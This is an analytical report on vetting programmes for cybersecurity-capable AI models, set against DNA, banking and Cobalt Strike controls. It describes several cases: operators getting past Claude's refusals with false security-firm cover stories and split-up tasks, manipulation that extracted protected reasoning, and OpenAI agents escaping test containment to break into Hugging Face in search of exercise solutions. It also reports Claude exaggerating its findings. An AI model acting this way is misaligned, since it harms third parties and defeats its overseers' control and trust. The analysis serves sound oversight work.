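Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the first control to fail. The operators got past it mainly by falsely telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and no copy had enough context to recognise the attack.

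Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The operators relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools, so Claude provided labour more than secret knowledge. A filter for dangerous knowledge would have let most of their requests through.

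Anthropic doesn't report that the operators ever had to prove they worked for anyone. The case is strong evidence against trusting a user's stated purpose, but it doesn't show whether the documentary checks in today's programmes work. To get Red Team Access now, the same group would need a registered company, certified testers and a recent contract or reference. A state could arrange all of that, but it would take longer than writing a cover story into a prompt, and the group would lose more if its account were closed.

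Usage monitoring detected the campaign because it went on for so long. At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human tester could do. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took.

Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on earlier detection. Banning the accounts couldn't undo the intrusions. There is evidence that the group had given other teams continuing access to some victims' systems, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

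Claude's mistakes limited the damage. It often exaggerated its findings, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. That was a 2025 model, and it would be unwise to count on later models making the same mistakes.

### Thousands of accounts with a few prompts each

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Distilling a competitor's model without permission matters for access controls, even though it damages no computers, because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

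An OpenAI experiment suggests that training on a model's full reasoning transfers more cybersecurity skill than training on its answers and reasoning summaries. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on material from a teacher model about as capable as Astra. One copy learned from the teacher's full reasoning, and the other from its final answers and the reasoning summaries that users normally see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

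OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a large-scale attempt to collect its models' protected reasoning that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning where the operators could read it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

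Users averaged four prompts each over the two days, so a limit on per-account usage would not have caught them. Anthropic has seen the same pattern in attempts to copy Claude. Its example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

In OpenAI's case, the sign-up checks failed to stop the operators from obtaining thousands of accounts, and a software bug let them use protected data from one conversation in another. OpenAI detected the campaign from the pattern across accounts. It then banned the accounts, fixed the bug, tightened sign-up and expanded its network monitoring.

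The models themselves remained vulnerable for longer. In internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT‑6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If those tests resemble real attempts, OpenAI had to rely mostly on account checks and other defences outside the model to protect GPT‑6 Astra.

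OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the maker of the open-weight Kimi models, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. This attribution is unconfirmed, and OpenAI gave no technical evidence for it. OpenAI also says it is unclear whether all the activity was connected.

US agencies had made a much broader accusation three weeks earlier. In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

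The agencies describe several ways to get around account checks. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the user's identity, and spread their requests over several providers so that none saw the whole operation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

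The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, but SecureWorld notes that they present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

If the agencies are right, account fraud shortens the head start that vetting is supposed to create. Z.ai and Moonshot AI made GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight models that came closest to restricted ones in cybersecurity. The models that the agencies accuse them of copying, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.5, were available to the public, so stricter vetting for Mythos or Daybreak Red would not have prevented this. It isn't clear how much any copying helped with cybersecurity, since Fable 5's filters blocked much of that subject.

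### Honest users caught by account checks

Stricter account checks also catch people who have done nothing wrong. On 8 November, many users complained that OpenAI had suddenly banned them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 found in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that the complaints came mostly from people who had resold access, shared accounts or bought subscriptions in countries where they cost less. But some said nobody else had used their accounts.

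OpenAI had not yet confirmed or explained the bans. On 20 November it said it had been removing whole networks of linked accounts, in some weeks tens of thousands of them, as 新智元 reported. This makes the complaints more plausible, but doesn't show how many of the bans were mistakes.

In an earlier and clearer mistake, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher had been reverse engineering software (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eleven days later, according to 机器之心, OpenAI apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A company responding to a break-in could not wait that long for access.

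The US agencies recommend that developers give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, because a warning would help them avoid detection. The agencies' signs of copying include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, which could also describe a security team responding to an emergency. SecureWorld warns that such signs can lead a developer to misjudge legitimate heavy users. These mistakes would be harder to correct than mistaken bans, because a defender who secretly receives worse answers may conclude that the model is bad at the job and not realise there is anything to appeal.

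### The Discord group and Mythos

The best-known report of outsiders using a restricted model concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 organisations, so the main controls were how it selected them and how secure the environments were where they and Anthropic's suppliers could access it.

A small group on the chat service Discord that collected information about unreleased AI models reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said this was possible partly because one member worked as a third-party contractor. The Next Web added that the group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Members told Bloomberg that they had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity.

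The evidence that the group had access is fairly good, since they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The evidence that they did no hacking is much weaker, because it comes from the group, who would be in trouble if they had.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It did not confirm the group's account of events or say whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg published the story, two weeks after the announcement.

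If the account is accurate, stricter vetting of members such as Apple or Microsoft would not have prevented the unauthorised access. The contractor presumably had a legitimate reason to use some of Anthropic's systems. Each supplier that handles a restricted model adds staff and login details that the developer must also protect.

Keeping the model's address obscure was also poor protection if somebody could guess it. It would be better to check each person's permission for that particular model, as the current programmes do by assigning access to named users or workspaces. In June, Anthropic required new Glasswing members to meet its security requirements before they got access to Mythos, but it is unclear whether this was related to the Discord case.

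There seems to be no confirmed public case of a vetted customer using Mythos or Daybreak Red to attack anyone. The closest case is that of this contractor, who is accused of helping outsiders gain access, not of carrying out an attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running as agents on the ExploitGym hacking exercises. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the exercises and were looking for them.

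The test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. Agents could install software only through an internal package server. With the usual classifiers off, containment was the main safeguard, and OpenAI's technical report shows that it had been failing for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training runs use a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of the activity. |
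| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the package server. An alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call team advises that they don't need to stop it. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the server fail. OpenAI discovers the takeover, shuts the server down and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. The next day, agents get out through a different flaw. |
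| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |

The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had also reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

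Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed the activity about six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

Vetting users could not have prevented this, because no user had asked for anything harmful. OpenAI's staff were running an authorised test on their own models for a sensible purpose, and would have passed any identity check. OpenAI might have prevented it by keeping the tests closed after the June alert or the July takeover until it understood how the agents were getting out, or by leaving some monitoring on. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

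Leaving every safeguard on would defeat the purpose of such a test, though, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. A monitor that allows attacks on the test's own targets but blocks attempts to leave the test environment would avoid most of this conflict. Vetted customers who run agents with reduced safeguards face a smaller version of the same risk, so the tests of whether models stay within scope matter to them too.

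The incident also showed a drawback of restricting access. Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's trusted access programme at the time of the attack. After commercial models blocked some of its analysis, it ran a Chinese model on its own machines instead (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet for the view that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

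Willison's point is a good one, but Hugging Face still contained the attack, so the blocks made its response harder without preventing it. It managed this because it has expert staff and the hardware to run a large model. A hospital with neither would have depended on a commercial model that might refuse to help. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for an attack that unfolds over a weekend, so defenders need approval before an emergency.

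OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. It also shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack and tightened control of its test systems, accepting that this would slow its research. Hugging Face closed the routes that the agents had used and replaced the exposed credentials. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

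### Why the cases give no rate

To estimate how common such failures are, one would need to know how many similar cases nobody noticed or published:

published cases = actual cases × share noticed × share of those published

Suppose developers have published ten cases of misuse, half of those they noticed. If they notice 80% of misuse, there were about 25 actual cases, but if they notice only 10%, there were 200. Readers can't tell which is true from the published reports alone.

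A rise in reported misuse is equally hard to interpret. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 labels for groups or campaigns to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 and one to the report on the 2025 espionage campaign. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it, and the two reports differ in scope.

The same uncertainty applies to the lack of confirmed attacks by vetted customers, which is reassuring only if such attacks are likely to be detected and disclosed. Suppose there had been ten attacks. If each had a 40% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be less than 1%. If each had only a 5% chance, it would be about 60%.

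Developers could test how well they detect unauthorised access and misuse by hiring people to apply with false documents, or to stage misuse from approved accounts without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many attempts are caught. The results would not show how much real misuse there is, but they would give some idea of how much can be concluded from the published cases.

The cases that become public are probably not typical. The spies made several requests a second, the copying campaign used thousands of accounts, and the agents at Hugging Face took tens of thousands of actions in a weekend. The Discord group showed its access to a journalist. Someone who sent a few careful requests a day from one stolen account would be much harder to notice, and the victim might never learn that an AI model had been involved.

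## Vetting in DNA synthesis, banking and security software

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes are less than a year old, and their published cases give little evidence of how often vetting fails. Makers of custom DNA, banks and the seller of the hacking tool Cobalt Strike have vetted customers for much longer to avoid serving dangerous ones, and outsiders have tested or measured some of the results.

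### Orders for dangerous DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a supplier by sending its sequence, and some laboratories make their own with a benchtop synthesiser. Suppliers can check whether the buyer is suitable to handle the material (customer screening) and compare the order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins (sequence screening). Many companies do both, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC).

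In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks by sending 38 suppliers lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The buyer was an organisation that does no laboratory work, and the delivery address was an office. Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped several fragments. Only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, called getting the fragments "surprisingly easy" in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*.

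Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen. Twelve of those 13 shipped, as did 24 of the 25 non-members, so membership made almost no difference.

The test is strong evidence that the checks failed against someone who made a modest effort to get round them. It doesn't show how the suppliers would have treated an undisguised order. It also doesn't test the customer check and the sequence check separately, because both the buyer and the sequence should have raised questions. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a better design, planned for 2024 and 2025, that varies the type of customer and the riskiness of the sequence.

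US guidance on DNA synthesis screening began in 2010 as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a presidential order later made screening a condition of federal funding, and how another order made that requirement uncertain in 2025.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. A certified supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers rather than rely on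 their own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories fall outside the policy, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

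*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other gaps that scientists see in the policy. Esvelt points out that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new synthesisers, although many older ones are already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work.

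Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want to keep secret which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

That secrecy matters because a refused buyer can try elsewhere. If 90% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order, a buyer who tries ten at random still has a good chance of finding one that ships:

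1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If a supplier that caught the order warned all the others, the buyer would succeed only by getting it past the first supplier they tried, a 10% chance. Sharing warnings can therefore matter as much as improving each company's own check. Under the new policy, reports of flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, which is a step towards this kind of sharing.

### What bank checks stop

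Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify customers before opening an account, and to find out who really owns a company that applies for one. The bank then monitors the account for unusual transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. These duties are part of a wider system to prevent money laundering, in which criminals disguise their income as legitimate. The system is meant to make crime less attractive by making the proceeds harder to use, and to create a trail when criminals use banks anyway.

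The authorities appear to seize very little of the proceeds of crime. Ronald Pol of La Trobe Law School in Australia estimates that 99.95% gets through, according to Ledger Insights' *Anti money laundering has less than 1% impact on crime*. United Nations figures based on 2009 data put the share at about 99.8%. Pol also found in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover, but cautions that the data are too poor for a definitive finding.

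Seizures are a poor measure of deterrence, though, because they leave out crimes that people decided not to commit and the extra expense for those who went ahead. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, uses Dutch police figures on drug traffickers who sent cash to Colombia in packages of €300,000. Changing small notes into €500 notes cost 3%, the courier took another 2% to 3%, and flights cost 0.5%. The total was €16,500 to €19,500 per package, not counting the broker's payments to coordinators, losses from intercepted packages and profit. An honest company could transfer the same sum through a bank for far less.

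The rules therefore impose a cost mainly on criminals, as a good check should. But a trafficker with a large profit margin can afford to pay 6%. The figures also come from only six investigations, and customs checks on cash account for some of the expense.

Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, concluded that anti-money-laundering rules helped investigators and prosecutors, but that the available data weakly suggested the rules had no major effect on crime. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025) still called the evidence of impact "disturbingly weak". If AI vetting works similarly, identity checks may do more to help investigators trace attackers than to keep them out.

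The volume of reports from banks can't settle the question. As with reports of AI misuse, a rise could mean either more laundering or better detection. Ferwerda (2018) points out that it could even mean less laundering, if better detection has deterred people from trying it.

Bank vetting also burdens honest customers. Ledger Insights lists small businesses and people excluded from banking among those burdened, but it gives no count of the people excluded, and the evidence on exclusion is thinner than the evidence on expense. Banks have an incentive to reject doubtful customers, because admitting a launderer risks a large fine while rejecting an honest customer loses only that customer's business. The cheapest option may be to refuse whole groups, such as charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking. An AI developer faces a similar choice when an unknown two-person testing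 firm applies for access.

Judge and Kashyap (2024) warn that the rules can also restrict civil liberties in ways people don't notice. They describe the history of the US system as largely a "one-way ratchet", with its aims and scope continually growing. Rules have recently expanded outside the US too, with accountants in Australia becoming subject to new duties in mid-2026. AI developers could easily add checks in the same way, because each new incident gives them a reason to add one and few people campaign to remove them.

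### Cobalt Strike and its unlicensed copies

Cobalt Strike is a penetration-testing program, first developed in 2012, that imitates an intruder inside a network. The tester installs a small program called a Beacon on a machine and controls it remotely from a server. Fortra, the security company that has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, takes steps to sell it only to legitimate customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* reports that criminals got it by stealing older versions and disabling the licence controls.

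Criminals have traded pirated copies of the program since the mid-2010s. Britain's National Crime Agency says it became a "go-to" tool for intruders, partly because its free training guides and videos let people with little skill use it. In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

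Even if Fortra vetted every buyer of Cobalt Strike perfectly, one leaked copy could supply any number of people who never apply. Its restrictions may also have hurt defenders, while criminals still had the program. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) includes a complaint that Cobalt Strike's policies left security vendors unable to defend against its misuse.

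In March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security warnings, to act against servers that criminals used. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this operation as larger and more complex than its crime unit's usual work of disrupting the servers behind a family of malware, because it required removing illegal copies of a legitimate product.

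Police followed in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. They took down 593 of them within a week, using almost 1.2 million technical clues that private companies had shared with each other and the police.

Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time between finding a criminal server and taking it down fell to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 domains, generally under US jurisdiction.

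Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks the servers criminals use to control infected machines, recorded a slower decline. The figures in the table come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025), *Botnet Threat Update Jul* and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). Sliver is a free, open-source program with a similar purpose.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
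|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

When Fortra announced its 80% fall, the Spamhaus count had dropped by only about a third since late 2023 and was rising again. Both figures may be right, because Fortra's refers to copies seen on a given day, as ITPro notes, while Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months. If criminals set up 20 servers a day and each lasts 35 days, about 700 are running at any time. If investigators cut the lifetime to seven days, 140 are running, an 80% fall, even though criminals set up as many as before.

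By early 2026, the Spamhaus count had also fallen by 80% from its late-2023 level. Spamhaus doesn't know whether the crackdown or a change in criminals' tactics caused the fall. Sliver's gain since late 2023 is about half the size of Cobalt Strike's loss, so switching to Sliver could explain only part of the fall. Testing tools' share of the servers linked to the 20 most common kinds of malware also fell, from about 49% in late 2023 to 39% in early 2026. Testing tools still accounted for 4,577 servers in the latest half-year, so criminals continue to use them widely.

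Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* likewise found that other tools were becoming more common, though Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the company's detections of offensive security tools that year.

### Which comparisons fit AI models

Five questions help to show which parts of this experience carry over to AI.

| | DNA order | Bank account | Cobalt Strike | Hosted AI model | Open-weight model |
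|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a customer copy it? | Yes, in a laboratory | No | Yes | Not the model itself, but its answers | Yes |
| Can the supplier see its use? | The order, but not the experiment | Transactions at that bank | Not with a cracked copy | Yes, with monitoring | Not once someone downloads it |
| Can the supplier withdraw access? | Only by refusing later orders | Yes | Not from a cracked copy | Yes | No |
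| Do suppliers share warnings? | Through the authorities, under the new US policy | With the authorities, and sometimes each other | Companies and police share server addresses | Only if developers choose to | They have no accounts to warn about |
| Where can a refused customer go? | A supplier that doesn't screen | Another bank, or cash | A cracked copy, or Sliver | Another developer, or an open-weight model | No one needs permission |

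A hosted model is most like a bank account, because the developer can see the requests and close the account without help from a court or an internet provider. A developer that keeps records can also read what a user asked for and what the model produced, whereas a bank sees the size and destination of a payment but often has to guess its purpose.

The comparison with banking fails where an attacker needs only one exploit. A drug business has to move money every month, so its bank gets many chances to notice. Banks can also sometimes freeze or recover a suspicious payment, but an AI developer can't recover an exploit once a customer has it. Developers therefore have more reason than banks to act before they fulfil a request, but less time to do so, since customers expect answers within seconds.

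Open-weight models are closer to cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The developer can't see who is using them or revoke access, and better vetting doesn't affect copies already in circulation. Cobalt Strike's history suggests that old versions can stay useful to criminals for years. An open-weight model might therefore remain dangerous long after vetted defenders have something better, especially to organisations that rarely install patches.

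But taking down open-weight models would be much harder. Fortra could go to court because the copies of Cobalt Strike were illegal, whereas developers publish open weights for people to download. Investigators could also find Cobalt Strike servers because each one has to communicate with its victims over the internet. An attacker can run a model on a private machine, use it to write an exploit and attack from somewhere else, so the victim sees no trace of the model. Hardware may offer the best chance of detecting misuse, because the largest models need expensive chips, and an attacker who rents them has to go through a cloud company that could check its customers.

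Benchtop synthesisers fall between a hosted service and a copied product. The laboratory owns the machine, but under the new policy the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A comparable lock on an open-weight model would be weaker, because users can rewrite the software that enforces the check. Weights that people have already downloaded are more like the older synthesisers that worry Gronvall. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to buy back old machines, but no such offer could recover every copy of a file.

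Another reason DNA screening is a poor guide to cybersecurity is that security testers and intruders need the same exploits. A DNA supplier can compare an order with the genes of known pathogens, and few customers have a good reason to order the dangerous ones, but cybersecurity has no equivalent list. DNA screening is a much better guide for AI models in biology, where it also acts as a second barrier. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model may still have to order the DNA from a supplier that screens orders, whereas an attacker with a working software exploit can use it straight away.

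## Who gets access, who decides and what users give up

OpenAI and Anthropic, like banks, have an incentive to prefer large, familiar organisations when choosing who can use their strongest cybersecurity models, and some of their rules favour those organisations directly.

### Who the rules leave out

Both companies let individuals apply only for their defensive tiers, regardless of skill. An independent researcher with Blue access can usually get a simple demonstration of a flaw but, as OpenAI's tests showed, can rarely get help combining several flaws into one attack. This matters to people who earn a living from bug bounties, because companies tend to pay more for a report that shows how far an attacker could get.

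Anthropic accepts a recent public credit for finding a flaw as evidence for Red Team Access, but only if the credit is in a firm's own name. A researcher can't apply for that tier even with ten personal credits. Anthropic lists no minimum size for a firm, so the researcher could register a company and publish the next discovery under its name. An attacker could register a company too, so the requirement may inconvenience honest researchers more than it stops attackers.

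Certificate requirements exclude people in a similar way. A two-person testing firm with no public credits or accreditation needs certificates for both testers. A company that wants its own staff to attack its systems must prove it has a security programme, using the cybersecurity section of its annual report, an independent audit or certificate of its security controls, or a bug bounty programme that has paid researchers for at least a year. A company listed on a stock exchange probably has one of these already. A private manufacturer with 80 employees may have none, and would have to pay for an audit or hire an approved testing firm.

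Some defenders can't apply because of where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and won't approve accounts where it is unavailable. Some regional limits are reasonable, since a developer can't check every country's identity documents equally well and may want to keep hostile states out. But a volunteer in an excluded country may maintain code that hospitals everywhere use.

Governments can get access through separate agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes an agreement with NATO's communications agency that gives the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak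 to protect civilian infrastructure. The EU agency used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have published fixes.

Ukraine is much poorer than the other countries that Fox and Lion names, so wealth alone doesn't decide which governments get help. Good relations with the United States seem to matter more, as the paper names no poor country that lacks them.

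The number of defenders shut out is hard to estimate. In September OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic expected to need the best tools. Many of the rest may never have applied, and OpenAI's count doesn't include refusals.

### Money, staff and permission

Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to protect themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). For a water company, these shortages are probably a bigger obstacle than permission now that Anthropic offers Defense Access.

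The strongest models are also expensive to run. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as smaller models. A budget that paid for a check every two weeks with a small model would cover about one check a year with Mythos. They add that many defenders lack the expertise to build a model into their daily work, and that hospitals and utilities can't keep shutting systems down to patch them.

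OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to defenders with limited resources. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. It probably costs OpenAI less than its face value. Split equally among 50,000 organisations, it would give each one $20,000 of credit, which could pay for a good deal of scanning but not for someone to install the repairs. A utility with one overworked technician might also struggle to use the credit well in six months. If OpenAI doesn't renew it, a utility that depends on Daybreak will have to pay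 for it or stop using it.

OpenAI offers some help from people. It has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides security services to thousands of US public bodies. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get training and hands-on assistance along with access. After recent attacks on US water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in credits. It reports that staff used this support to develop and verify patches while the water kept running. Credits seem most likely to lead to repairs when paired with such help.

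ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million, also in credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws. At the price per patch of OpenAI's Linux run, that would pay for more than 27,000 draft patches. But between May and November, open-source maintainers patched only about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported. At that pace, 27,000 patches would take about 25 years. The comparison is crude because it combines two companies' prices and very different projects. Still, credits alone won't give volunteers more time to review code, so paying maintainers for their time would probably help more.

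Permission matters much more to specialists. A penetration tester already has the time and skill to use an exploit, so a model's refusal may be the only thing stopping them. Specialists' access also affects organisations that lack staff, such as small hospitals, which often have to hire outside help. If only large testing firms can get the best models, a small hospital may pay more for a test or go without one.

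### What users give up

Both companies check individuals' identities, so researchers cannot stay anonymous to the developer. Some researchers publish under pseudonyms, partly because companies have threatened to sue people who report flaws. A thief could also use the identity records to learn whose accounts are worth stealing.

Users also give up some confidentiality in exchange for access. Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention, and OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. The stored conversations may describe a client's network or an unpatched flaw. Anthropic has a newer system that lets organisations store their own records, but it doesn't help a researcher working alone.

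In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue users to say that from 29 November it would also use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", as Johnson reported. This would apply even to users who had turned off the setting that allows training on their conversations.

This was a reversal, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*. Advanced Account Security, which individual Daybreak users must turn on, automatically switches off the training setting, so Blue sessions had been exempt from training by default. The change didn't apply to business and enterprise accounts.

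Users had two main objections. Some worried that OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses. Others handle unpublished flaws from client projects, and a tester who has promised a client confidentiality can't put the client's data into a training set, whatever the developer plans to do with it.

After the protests, OpenAI sent a second email promising personal users a way to exclude their Daybreak sessions from training, according to Cornelißen, who cites the news site Runtime Wire. For safety purposes, OpenAI could still use sessions that a safety review had flagged. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then told CyberScoop that users could continue to opt out of training. He said the data OpenAI collected would help prevent abuse and that OpenAI would not train on defenders' work.

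Matin's account is narrower than the first email, which listed safeguards as only one part of improving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI keeps to it, the company has largely answered the worry about competition. The confidentiality problem is harder to solve, because legitimate security work often looks suspicious and a safety review may flag it. Cornelißen also objects that users must now find and turn on an opt-out to protect data that used to be protected automatically.

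Cornelißen advises teams to move professional work to business accounts. This is sensible for a firm, but less practical for someone who maintains an open-source project alone. Individuals therefore get weaker privacy terms from both companies, as well as less access.

### The power to choose which firms prosper

The largest security vendors may gain customers as well as better tools. Axios argued in June that security companies used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

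OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors when it expanded Daybreak in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By early September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services built on OpenAI's cybersecurity models. A start-up without approval to use those models has to build on a general model that refuses more of its requests, even if its product is otherwise better.

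OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells Claude Security, so some of the vendors asking it for access may be competitors. Axios doesn't report either company rejecting an applicant for being a competitor, but an applicant who suspected this would have little way to find out.

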